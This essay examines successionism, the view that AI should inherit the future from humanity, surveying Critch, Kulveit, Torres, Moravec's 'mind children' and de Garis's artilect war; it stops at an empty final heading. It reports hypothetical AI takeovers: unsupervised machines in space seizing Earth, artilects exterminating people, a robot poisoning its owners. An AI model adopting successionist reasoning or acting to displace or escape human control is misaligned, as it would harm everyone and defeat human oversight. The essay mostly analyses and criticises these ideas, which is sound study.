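# Successionism: the idea that AI is humanity's rightful heir, and why it appeals to those who build AI

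## What successionism is and what has to be explained

Successionism is the view that artificial minds should take over the future from humanity, or that it would be acceptable if they did. In September 2025, an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences discussed one version of this view: creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to take their place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that when a former congressman said there that he wanted AI to stay a tool for human flourishing, the organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, told him he was in probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

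The name seems to come from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who chose it "for lack of a better term" in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He meant something harsher than the definition above. A successionist in Critch's sense expects machines to cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts that, so someone who only thinks of AI as a new species doesn't qualify.

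Critch also focused more on what people will tolerate than on doctrine. His list of attitudes that can lead to successionism includes selfishness (he compares it to that of tobacco companies that get rich by making people sick), fixation on short-term goals, and anger at humanity for harming the environment and other species. It also includes willingness to sacrifice humanity for a technologically transformed future, romantic attachment to an AI, and "AI parentism", which means seeing AI systems as humanity's children. Only some of these involve believing that AI deserves to inherit the world. Vox reporter Sigal Samuel uses "successionist" only for people committed to a cause. The successionists she describes see AI as the rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. They think it is wrong to restrain AI, or even to align it with human values (roughly, to make it pursue what people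 want), and they would hand over the world to it even if humanity went extinct.

A developer who doesn't care what happens to humanity after he has made his money can be a successionist under Critch's definition but not under Samuel's. Someone who wants AI to run a world full of contented humans is a successionist under the wide definition but not under Critch's. Any estimate of the number of successionists depends heavily on which of these people it includes.

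### Who steers, and who is there to experience it

The successor in these arguments is nearly always a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. This definition covers only ability, so a superintelligence may or may not be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, so someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog. A superintelligence could in principle be more like a car, in that someone who damaged it would wrong at most its owner.

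So an AI might take over two quite different things from us. Control successionism is the view that AI, not humans, should steer the future, whether or not humans survive. Its mild form is the reasonable hope that AI will make possible better forms of government than human bureaucracies, with their corruption and muddle. Its extreme form is the idea that humans should not make any choices or judgments about the future, perhaps not even in their own lives, and that AI systems should make them of their own volition.

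Experiential successionism is the view that a world containing only AI minds could be at least as good as one with humans. On this view, AIs replace us as the beings who feel things and whose lives go well or badly.

Neither view implies the other. A person can want a wise machine to govern humanity forever because human lives are what matter to her. Another can agree that a world of blissful digital minds would be good but still oppose any attempt to bring it about, because the people alive now never agreed to it. The two views also depend on different facts. If AI systems turn out to have no experiences, then on most accounts of value nothing would matter to anyone in a world with only AI, and experiential successionism would fail. Control successionism could still hold, since a system might govern well without feeling anything, provided there were still humans or animals to govern for.

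Taking AI interests seriously does not make someone a successionist, because people can have obligations to AIs without being obliged to hand them the planet. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous", but he also thinks that flat denials of AI moral patienthood are unsound.

The word "could" in the experiential view deserves some suspicion too. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable, then behave as if they had established the much bolder claim that the succession we are likely to get if nobody prevents it will be good. The modest claim is hard to refute because it needs only one good case among all possible futures, while the bolder one is about the particular machines that companies are going to build.

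### Loss of control, dwindling, killing

People who discuss the replacement of humanity use the same words for at least three outcomes. Humans might live on, perhaps in great comfort, in a civilisation they no longer control. They might die out voluntarily over several generations, as people come to prefer compassionate, articulate AIs as their descendants to having children of their own. Or the machines, or people using them, might kill everyone.

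These can overlap. Critch puts about 35% on humanity losing control of one of the first AGI systems (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) in a way that leads to extinction. He puts a further 50% on a slower route, in which people cede control bit by bit. Industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, grow, while those that serve only humans, such as healthcare and farming, shrink. Pollution, resource depletion or war then kills the survivors, most likely in the 2040s. Critch calls this slow route "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans", but it would be voluntary only for the people who chose it. These are one person's forecasts, and he says he does not expect debate to change his mind about when AGI will arrive.

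Approval of the mildest outcome can be mistaken for approval of the worst, as happened to the blogger Scott Alexander in October 2026. Alexander had written an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that a superintelligence would want to kill everyone, and challenged him to debate the danger. He argued that scientists should have time to make such systems safe, but opposed a permanent ban on building them, because he thought it would condemn humanity to perpetual childhood or an early death. Some readers took this as a preference for human disempowerment. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a long-standing critic of Silicon Valley futurism, went further and classed Alexander as a "pro-extinctionist" in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026).

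Alexander's own position is clearer in another essay, which *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes at some length. He would let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity, but only after people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. So although his letter warned about being killed, he approves of losing control under a condition that nobody yet knows how to meet.

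Torres does have an argument for treating the outcomes as one. Another essay from the same month, *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), separates a "coexistence view", on which superior beings arrive and ordinary humans stay, from a "replacement view", on which ordinary humans go. Torres thinks coexistence is wholly implausible, because humans would be useless to the new rulers and would use up resources they could put to other purposes. This may be right, though it assumes that the rulers would judge us by our usefulness, which an aligned AI is supposed not to do. Even if it is right, it is a prediction about where a handover leads. Someone who favours a handover but doesn't expect extinction to follow may be badly mistaken, but he meets neither of Critch's two conditions, foreseeing extinction and accepting it.

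People can also expect succession without approving of it. Teslo describes a man at one of the big AI labs who told her that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome. He saw no other option once superintelligence exists, and thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. He sounded resigned and should not be counted as an enthusiast for succession. His position is still not harmless because, as Teslo points out, it is hard to see what democracy would mean in the world he expects, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

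### Transhumanism, posthumanism and effective accelerationism

Three related movements are often found in the same circles as successionism. Transhumanists want to improve humans by giving them much longer lives, sharper minds and eventually the ability to upload their minds. Posthumanists, as Vox uses the term, want us to give rise to descendants that go beyond humanity, whether or not those descendants start out as people. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, treats speeding up technology as a good in itself, on the grounds that the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems and we ought to help it do so. Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not much matter whether intelligence runs on cells or on chips. An accelerationist therefore need not want humans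 gone, but has one less reason to object if AI replaces them.

Successionism is hardest to distinguish from transhumanism because of uploading. Uploading a mind would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings as software, including the person's memories and character. Nobody can do this, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has signed up to have it done to his own brain when he dies, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post that humanity could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or avoid being replaced by working out how to merge with the machines. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's operating system and then has nothing left to do.) Elon Musk used the same image in an October 2026 post, calling the spread of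 superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers concluded that he now wanted machines to replace humans, although he didn't say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards.

Tech Policy Press' *digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* briefly argues that uploading everyone would not be a way of surviving. If a copy of you could run on a computer while you were still alive, and that copy were you, you would be in two places at once. Selves can't be duplicated like that, so the copy is somebody else. If this is sound, a programme that uploads everyone and discards the bodies kills the whole species and leaves behind digital copies who are different people. A defender can reply that a person is a pattern of memory and character, not a particular organism, and that what we care about in survival could carry over even if strict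 identity does not. Philosophers have not settled this, so people can disagree about whether the same mass upload would be transhumanism's greatest success or successionism carried out by killing.

This also bears on Torres's main complaint about the word "successionism", that it makes a fairly broad movement look narrow. Many people in Silicon Valley who would hate to see a separate race of machines displace us are content for transformed humans to replace the biological species. Torres is right that the two attitudes can lead to the same outcome for anyone who declines to be transformed. But the reasons behind them differ. A person who expects to have his mind uploaded is looking forward to his own future, while the successionist is asked to welcome a future he will not be in, which is much stranger psychologically.

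### Why a builder might welcome it

One hypothesis about the people who build AI explains this strange attitude as a chain of four steps:

1. The successionist story gives the builder a role in cosmic history.
2. That role recasts what humanity stands to lose as a legacy, something it leaves behind.
3. As a legacy, the loss becomes acceptable.
4. Having accepted it, the builder acts differently: he takes risks he would otherwise have refused, say, or stays in a job he would otherwise have quit.

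Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which Teslo regards as the best account of the impulse to welcome our own demise, contains the first half of this in a very pure form. Davis proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon", so humanity's purpose was to make its successors. An essay can show that this story is available, but not that it has moved anyone at a lab.

The hypothesis draws largely on Kulveit. He observes that most people who advance AI know the basic case that it could end badly but advance it anyway, and that, like everyone else, they want to be the heroes of their own stories. Ideas that relieve the discomfort of this conflict will tend to spread, whether or not they are true. They have to let people believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism does all of this, but so do more ordinary justifications,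 such as that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first, or that the risk is not so high. Kulveit thinks successionism is less common than these.

Kulveit's account also partly reverses the order of the four steps. In his version, people are already building AI and adopt the belief to feel better about it. In the last of the four steps, the belief changes what people do. Both could happen, since a belief that comforts builders could also keep them building, but the two claims need different evidence. If the belief only ever follows the work, removing it might change how builders talk but very little about what they build, since money and competition would still be there.

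An earlier step in the argument can also fail. A builder may enjoy the cosmic role and still regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe. Teslo's resigned man seems to have accepted disempowerment without any talk of legacy, and Critch's selfish and short-sighted types never needed a grand story. The hypothesis could at best explain some of the builders who accept displacement.

Explaining the appeal of successionism would also not show whether it is true. A patient may badly want a lump to be harmless, and it may really be harmless. Kulveit says he is examining why the ideas spread "irrespective of their truth value", but one commenter on his post still objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and added that someone could write much the same analysis of the AI safety movement. The objection is fair. But if AI developers would find successionism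 attractive whether or not it were true, their attraction to it is poor evidence that it is true, and the case for it has to rest on the arguments they give.

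## Machines as children: Moravec's argument from inheritance

The gentlest argument for giving way to machines is that they are our children. It comes mainly from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who spent most of the 1970s trying to make a robot cross a room. His book *Mind Children* (1988) gave the idea its name, and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* updated it ten years later. Established academic presses published both books, Harvard the first and Oxford the second.

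### From genes to culture to machines

Moravec starts from the claim that humans have two kinds of heredity, a biological one carried by DNA and a cultural one passed from mind to mind by example, language and books. The cultural kind changes much faster. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), an essay summarizing the argument, he adds that culture is already by far the larger part of us when measured as information.

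Until now culture has needed human bodies, because books are no use without readers. But printing and then computers moved more and more of it outside our heads, and Moravec expected nearly every essential human function, mental or physical, to have an artificial counterpart before long. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without us, leaving our DNA "out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover, a term he borrowed from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first living things were clay crystals, and that DNA at first helped them and later replaced them. Moravec expected machines to replace us in the same way.

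*Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec's synopsis of *Robot*, treats intelligent machines as inevitable in the near term, barring cataclysms, even if nobody wants this outcome. Every improvement in robots pays whoever makes, sells or uses them, and competition pushes companies to automate.

In Moravec's scenario, people retire once robots do all the work. Governments would tax the robot industries and use the money to lower the pension age step by step until it reached birth. Moravec told Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that this would "retire the entire human race". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) keeps people in charge during the retirement by denying robots the vote and building obedience to the law into the character of each automated company. The arrangement breaks down in space. In the version he gave Charles Platt for *Superhumanism*,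 a 1995 *Wired* profile, a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division there unsupervised. The machines compete for matter and sunlight, evolve quickly, and eventually want the Earth for their own purposes.

Moravec gives inconsistent accounts of what happens to people then, though he is equally cheerful about all of them. In the 1991 essay, "meek humans would inherit the earth" and live on in a sort of nature preserve paid for by industry in space, but they would control nothing beyond it. He told Platt that humanity would not last long once the machines came for the planet, but that the takeover would be "swift and painless", which sounds like killing. In the synopsis, we enjoy a comfortable retirement and then "fade away".

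In the synopsis, Moravec then turns this forecast into advice, that we should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Nothing in the forecast supports that advice, since an inevitable process can still be dreadful, and it doesn't need our help. His moral argument depends almost entirely on describing the machines as our "progeny". Parents owe their children a good start and eventually make way for them, so if machines are our children, perhaps we owe them the same.

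### The dates, and how they have held up

Moravec got his dates from the eye. The retina picks out about a million edges and movements in each image, and handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions for each such detection. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, multiplied these figures together and then scaled up, taking the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

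1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second for the retina

1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions per second for the brain

His figure in *Mind Children* had been ten trillion. His predicted dates also changed, as Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In 1974 he thought a crash programme on the scale of Apollo could produce the necessary computer in about ten years. By 1988 he expected a $10,000 machine with the power of a brain by 2020 or 2030, and by 1998 a $1,000 one by about 2030. He predicted robots with the abilities of a lizard in the 2000s, a mouse in the 2010s, a monkey in the 2020s and a human in the 2030s.

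Moravec's hardware forecast has done well. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2015) found that actual prices were close to his 1997 trend line. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in 2025 for about $2,000, does roughly a hundred trillion arithmetic operations a second. These are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but his forecast is still impressively close for one made in the 1990s. This supports his trend line but not his claim that a brain does only this much computing.

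Moravec's predictions about robots have done worse. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) admitted that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not appeared. He then correctly predicted small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005 (iRobot was selling one in 2002), but he also predicted "universal" robots that could do many different jobs by 2010, and those did not arrive.

Moravec also got the order wrong. He pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by rising water, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected robots to learn to see and move first, as animals did, and to reason like people last. Machines can now hold a fluent conversation about almost anything, while general-purpose robots are still rare in homes. The machines learned to converse from enormous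 quantities of human writing rather than through physical trial and error in our kitchens, as Moravec imagined, and this affects how much they resemble children.

### Becoming your own heir

Moravec thought that some people might survive as their own heirs. He held that a person is a pattern, not a particular organism, a view he called pattern-identity. On this view, the process going on in someone's head and body is what matters, and the rest is "mere jelly".

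*The Universal Robot* describes how a person's mind might be moved to a computer. A robot surgeon opens your skull while you are awake, scans the top few millimetres of your brain and writes a program that imitates that layer. You compare the program's signals with the brain's until they match. The surgeon then switches the program in, removes the tissue it has replaced and moves on to the next layer. At the end your skull is empty, you have never lost your train of thought, and you find yourself in a new body in the style and colour of your choice.

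The story is persuasive because it doesn't seem right to say that you died at any particular layer. But one could also conclude that people can die gradually. The problem of copies also remains, since the surgeon could have left the brain in place and run the program beside it.

Moravec then imagines the uploaded person thinking 10,000 times faster, turning down his boredom and adding memory, until his friends complain that he is more like the machines than the human he once was. By this point he differs little from a robot that was never human, and being replaced by machines starts to seem much the same as becoming them. Moravec seems content with this. In his abstract, he describes humanity as either producing "a worthy successor" or transforming itself into something quite new, depending on your point of view.

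But uploading people and building robots that inherit their culture are very different events for the people involved. If pattern-identity is right, uploading saves the particular people whose brains the surgeon scanned. A robot that has learned from human culture doesn't have any particular person's memories or character, so on Moravec's own theory of what a person is, no person survives in it. He can still call the robot an heir, but not a way for us to live on. He did suggest to Platt that future machines might resurrect us all by tracing every atom backwards in time. But the machines would have to want to do this, and it is doubtful that physics would allow it.

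People still conflate the two ideas. In the Guardian article *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) relays an AI researcher's account of a recent dinner party in Silicon Valley. The host marvelled that he and his guests were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds instead. This is one guest's paraphrase, so the wording may not be exact. But the uploading he described would keep the parent alive instead of creating an heir.

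### "A continuation of us"

When Platt suggested that the machines would eventually bring about our demise, Moravec said he didn't consider it a demise. He called the robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. Platt also asked whether robots were a substitute for children, because cancer treatment had left Moravec infertile at about thirty. Moravec said no, explaining that he had been obsessed with robots long before the cancer and that he had two stepchildren.

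Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought Moravec's vision monstrous. He had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and had fled Nazi Germany as a Jewish boy in 1936. In his lecture *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("Artificial intelligence as the final solution of the human question"), Weizenbaum (1990) told an Austrian audience that his colleagues were calling, without any regret, for humanity to disappear. He doubted that anyone could build such machines but thought this hardly mattered. He had read perhaps 25 reviews of *Mind Children*, and the reviewers all asked whether its predictions were feasible. He thought they had missed the point, which was that such ideas prepare people to see a nuclear war, for example, as not so bad because we are going to vanish anyway.

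In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, a later conversation with Weizenbaum, Pörksen pressed him on the Nazi comparison. Weizenbaum granted that Moravec did not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror every morning, but he thought Moravec and the Nazis shared the degradation of human beings and the fantasy of a perfect new man. The Nazis portrayed Jews as vermin, and AI researchers called the brain a "meat machine". In his view, both metaphors destroy respect for people and make their end seem bearable. He also accused men in AI of "uterine envy". Like Platt's question, this is a guess about motives and has no bearing on whether machines are like children.

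The Nazi comparison is unfair to Moravec in that the Nazis murdered people and he wanted everyone to have a pension. It also fits the image of children poorly, because that image makes humans proud parents rather than degrading them. But a flattering metaphor could make our end seem as bearable as an insulting one could, perhaps more so. Weizenbaum noticed the flattery in Moravec's claim that we could be proud of the machines when they called themselves our successors, and pointed out that we wouldn't be there to be proud.

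### Earlier and later versions

These ideas were around before 1988. Weizenbaum remembered a seminar with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, about twenty years before his lecture, where participants discussed where people's loyalty would lie if humanity came into conflict with intelligence in the universe. Weizenbaum was the only one there who sided with humanity.

The idea of mechanical successors is much older than AI research. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a newspaper there a letter called "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, that we were creating our own successors, and that we would become to them what horses and dogs are to us. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, though he may have been partly joking.

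In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined humanity's heirs as altered humans who would replace their bodies with machinery, join their brains together and leave for space. Those who preferred to stay as they were would keep the Earth, which would become a "human zoo" managed so well that they might not notice they were in one.

Minsky used Moravec's image most directly. In "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", a 1994 *Scientific American* article, he answered yes, "but they will be our children". He added that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that we must not let their work go to waste. The computer scientist Richard Sutton also talks of AI as offspring, though he bases his case on the history of the universe.

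Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has probably pushed the comparison hardest since then. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) and other essays, he treats AIs as descendants who don't share our DNA, and asks why we should fear them more than our biological descendants.

### How like children are they?

Moravec was more right about descent than he had reason to expect. Today's language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, get most of their information from human writing, so they come out of human culture more directly than any robot in his books. It doesn't matter much that they lack our genes, since Moravec's stepchildren lacked his, and an adopted child is no less a child. But descent from human culture can't be enough to make something our heir, because tax codes and nerve gas share it.

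Shared values would be a better reason, and *The Universal Robot* promises machines "sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values". But the heirs in Moravec's story are the machines least likely to have kept our values. The machines that share our goals are the "tame" ones, which have the law built into them. According to the synopsis, the future belongs to the "wild" ones, which are beyond our constraints and have been through a long competition that rewards whatever wins.

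It is an open question whether present AI has inherited human values. Training on human writing gives a model a great deal of information about what people value, and companies then train it further to behave well. But a model can have that information without sharing those values. Human children are more likely to share their parents' values because they are born with roughly the same emotions.

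Hanson replies that children don't keep our values either. Many of our ancestors would have found our values revolting, and our descendants probably will too, but we don't usually think this gives anyone the right to stop their descendants from changing. He thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future in general. This is a good answer to people who want their values to last for ever, but a weaker reason to relax about AI, because human values have so far drifted within limits set by a common biology, and nothing guarantees that machines will stay within them.

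Moravec's analogy is more awkward when it comes to care between the generations. He concedes that only some children "can be convinced to care for elderly parents", and he expects tame superintelligences to look after us only for a while. The humans in his account don't act much like parents either. In the 1994 essay he foresees few qualms about keeping even very superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because a robot can be built to enjoy it. We would think badly of a father who bred sons to enjoy working for him without pay or a vote. AI companies today own their models, sell their labour and retire them when better ones arrive. This is ordinary business if the models have no experiences, but then they are not much like children, and if they do have experiences, the companies look more like slave owners than parents.

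Moravec's 1995 claim that robots no more mean our extinction than children do depends on how humans die out. When a new generation grows up, the old one dies of old age, as it would have anyway, and there are still people afterwards. If machines kill everyone, they take years of life from people who would otherwise have lived, and nobody is left. The claim is much stronger if people have fewer and fewer children, live full lives alongside the machines, and the last of them dies in comfort at ninety. Nobody then dies early, but the human line still ends. Whether this is a loss depends on whether it matters that there are humans in the future or only that something carries on their culture. Moravec thinks the culture is what matters. The comparison with children can't show that he is right, because ordinary children carry on both the human line and its culture, so their parents never have to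 choose between them.

Even in this mild version, the comparison between machines and children is strange. If the retirement age falls to birth, a girl born in 2060 will be retired before she has ever worked. The comparison treats her as an elderly parent who should make way for her children, though many of the machines will be older than she is.

The comparison with children also makes it easier for Moravec to avoid the question of consent. Parents don't ask their neighbours for permission to have a child, so it might seem unfair to demand everyone's permission to build AI. Moravec told Platt that progress "is inflicted on people", as evolution is, and that those who disliked it would get used to it. A moment later he said that he was only giving people a choice. They could decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious. These would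 be real choices, but someone who buys a housecleaning robot has not agreed to be replaced by its successors, which would also replace people who never bought one.

I think we let people have children without asking us mainly because their children won't stop us from having our own.

AI succession differs from a parent making way for a child. A father who steps aside for his son is generous because he gives up his own place. Several thousand people at a handful of companies build the AI "children", but everyone would have to give way to them, including other people's actual children. A builder who wants humanity to step aside is therefore giving up the places of about eight billion other people along with his own.

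Moravec could answer that we are all the machines' parents, because everybody's culture went into them. This is almost literally true of language models, whose training text includes the work of nearly anyone who has written much online. But supplying the material is different from deciding to have a child. If a clinic used a man's stored sperm without asking him, he would have a biological child, but he would not have agreed to leave that child everything he owned.

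Hanson has a better answer, which is that other people's children displace us anyway. In eighty years strangers will hold every office and own nearly all the property, and a person without children has no more say in this than in AI. Hanson also argues, in *The Age of Em* (2016), that humans could live on their investments in a machine economy, as retired people do now. He is right that nobody is entitled to have his own descendants run the world. But strangers' children take over jobs and houses as these become vacant, and my children can compete with them. If machines did every job better than any human could, my children would have nothing to compete for. Investments are safe only while somebody enforces the property laws, and after a handover the machines would be the ones enforcing them.

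Moravec's best reply doesn't depend on comparing machines to children. He told Platt that sooner or later something will come along that we can't deal with, such as a large comet or a change in the sun, and that we can survive it only by changing ourselves fundamentally. If the alternative to machine heirs is no heirs, many people would prefer the machines. But the sun should leave the Earth habitable for something like a billion years, so this is hardly a reason for humans to make way for machines in the 2040s. Nor does it require anyone to make way, since people who want something of humanity to outlast the Earth could send machines to the stars and go on living here.

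## Machines as gods: de Garis's artilects and the acceptance of mass death

Moravec expected people to retire in comfort before the machines replaced them, but Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher born in 1947, expected billions to die violently over the same machines. He kept trying to build them. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) calls them "artilects", short for "artificial intellects", and thinks they would be so far above us that we could reasonably call them gods.

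He had been making this kind of forecast since 1989. De Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, expected brain-like computers with millions or even billions of artificial neurons within one or two generations, and thought the dispute over them would become the world's main political issue. *The Artilect War* went online in 2001 and came out in print in 2005.

### The artificial brain

De Garis came to AI late. He studied mathematics and physics in Australia, tutored Cambridge undergraduates, got bored working with computers in industry, and at forty went back to university in Brussels for a doctorate. There he evolved neural networks instead of designing them. These networks are sets of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass signals through connections of varying strength.

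De Garis's early networks had 16 units and 256 connections, and he wrote the connection strengths as a string of 2,048 ones and zeros. He explains the method with a pair of stick legs on a screen. You generate a hundred random strings, let each resulting network move the legs, and measure how far they walk. You then copy the best strings, swap sections between them, flip a few digits at random and throw the worst away. After hundreds of rounds, the legs walk quite well.

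De Garis thought that if one neural network could control walking, others could control turning, detect signals or decide what to do next, and that enough of them joined together would be an artificial brain. In 1993, at a research lab in Kyoto, he began announcing that he would build one with a billion neurons by 2001. People laughed at him, since most researchers at the time were using tens or hundreds.

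To get the necessary speed, de Garis wanted to evolve networks directly in chips that software can rewire. Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, built the hardware, which they called the CAM-Brain Machine. By 2001 it could evolve a module of about a thousand neurons in a few seconds and store 64,000 modules. De Garis put the total at 75 million neurons and said this was only one order of magnitude short of his promise. That was a fair claim about the number of neurons, but somebody still had to connect the modules by hand to make a brain, and some modules failed to evolve at all. De Garis admitted that he had no artificial brain to show and that journalists were getting impatient.

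His next employer, a Brussels lab called Starlab, went bankrupt in 2001, and he published his last paper on the machine in 2002. He moved to Utah State University and then to China, where he won a four-year grant of three million yuan (about $436,000) in 2008 to build the country's first artificial brain. He signed a conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, as director of the "China-Brain Project". He retired in late 2010, before the four-year term ended.

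De Garis never came close to building anything dangerous, and AI developed differently. Today's language models learn mainly by gradient descent, which works out how to adjust each connection to reduce the network's errors, while de Garis relied on random changes and selection. But he was right that when large networks are grown instead of designed, nobody understands them well enough to predict reliably what they will do.

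### Trillions of trillions of trillions

His argument that artilects are possible is mostly about how many atoms there are. Chip makers had been doubling the number of components on a chip every year or two, and de Garis expected this to continue until a single atom stored one bit, in about 2020. A large asteroid has about 10⁴⁰ atoms. If each of them could switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (a thousandth of a trillionth of a second), then:

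10⁴⁰ atoms × 10¹⁵ switches per second = 10⁵⁵ per second for the asteroid

10¹⁵ connections × 10 bits per second = 10¹⁶ per second for a human brain

The asteroid is ahead by a factor of 10³⁹, or a thousand trillion trillion trillion. De Garis thinks even this is far too low, because a quantum computer with N bits can be in a combination of 2ᴺ states at once. But reading out the answer gives only one result, so quantum computers are much faster than ordinary ones only on certain kinds of problem.

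Heat is a bigger difficulty. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in the 1960s that erasing a bit always releases heat, at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If the asteroid erased a bit every time one of its switches flipped, it would give off tens of millions of times as much power as the sun. De Garis knew this and proposed reversible computing, whose circuits never erase bits and so in principle need not produce heat. Real reversible circuits still produce some, and more the faster they run. Correcting errors also erases bits. The factor of 10³⁹ therefore requires circuits that run almost perfectly at enormous speed.

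The argument would hold even without most of those zeros, since a machine a thousand times as capable as a person would be alarming enough. The step from computing power to intelligence is weaker, and some of de Garis's colleagues accused him of assuming that one brings the other. He answered that a fertilised egg grows into an intelligent, conscious creature, so scientists can eventually learn how to build one too. This is a good reason to think it possible, but it gives no indication of when. His dates have not held up well, since memory chips in 2026 still use many thousands of atoms per bit.

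De Garis tried to recruit the philosopher Peter Singer to write about the ethics of artilects. Singer replied that he couldn't decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgists

De Garis expects the prospect of artilects to split humanity. Cosmists want to build them because they see this as humanity's destiny. Terrans want to prevent it because nobody could be sure that artilects would not exterminate us, perhaps as casually as we swat a mosquito. Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* adds the Cyborgists, who want to become artilects by adding machinery to their brains.

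De Garis calls it naive to think that merging with the machines would avoid the conflict, because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. He also doubts that much of the person would be left. He estimates that with a few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry in the brain, the human part would do only about a trillionth of a trillionth of the thinking. A mother who added even a grain of it to her baby's brain, he says, would in effect have killed her baby. He reasons that if becoming an artilect would leave almost nothing of the old Hugo de Garis, he might as well build one from scratch and regard it as his child.

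De Garis imagines the war starting slowly. Talking computers and household robots sell well and get cleverer every year, until something goes wrong, perhaps a robot poisoning its owners. Frightened voters demand a ban on machines above a certain level of intelligence, and eventually every country adopts one. A few hundred Cosmists then set up a secret colony on an asteroid, posing as miners or as a religious order. There they work on artilects and on weapons, such as a plague of microscopic robots that destroys human brains. When the Terrans find out, they threaten to vaporise the colony, and the Cosmists threaten Earth in return.

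In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the cryptographer Hal Finney (1997) responded to an interview in which de Garis had already described the two camps. Finney noticed that de Garis's scenario resembled Moravec's, in which the machines also go into space first.

### Where the billions come from

De Garis calls the asteroid story speculation and says its details don't matter much, because any major war late this century would cause "gigadeath", his word for deaths in the billions. He gets this figure by extending the trend in the death tolls of major wars since Napoleon to 2100. He doesn't give the data, but the extrapolation is easy to try. The Napoleonic Wars killed very roughly 5 million people and the Second World War about 70 million, a fourteenfold increase in 130 years. If the toll kept multiplying at that rate, the worst war of 2100 would kill about 1.6 billion.

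The number isn't absurd, but it depends heavily on how one extrapolates from past wars. If the toll rises by the same amount each year instead of multiplying, a war in 2100 would kill about 150 million people. If one keeps the multiplying curve but starts from the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 25 million people by 1864, the toll would be about half a billion. No war since 1945 has killed anywhere near 70 million people. We can't predict much about the next war from a curve through two or three of the worst in history.

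*Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, projects the toll from a different figure, the roughly 200 million people who died for political reasons in the twentieth century, on the grounds that better weapons will kill more. But many of those 200 million died in purges and famines that required no advanced weapons. De Garis himself attributes 50 million deaths to starvation under Mao.

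The trend also doesn't fit the war he describes. Past wars killed tens of millions because large states fought each other for years with mass armies. In his scenario, nearly the whole world is on one side and a few hundred people on an asteroid are on the other. Billions die only if those few hundred have a weapon that can kill billions. They might, but then the death toll depends mostly on an assumption about the weapon rather than on the history of war.

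His evidence that people would feel strongly enough to fight is also thin. He used to ask his lecture audiences to vote, expecting about 10% to be Cosmists, and they kept splitting roughly in half. But people who go to a lecture on godlike machines are not a fair sample of humanity. He also found that most of them were torn between the two views, as he was, and people who are torn are usually not fanatical enough to fight.

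De Garis describes two ways people could be killed, a war between humans and an extermination by artilects. The weaknesses in his forecast of the war don't reduce the danger of extermination, because an artilect that wanted us dead would not need Cosmists and Terrans to fight first.

### A cost he could see

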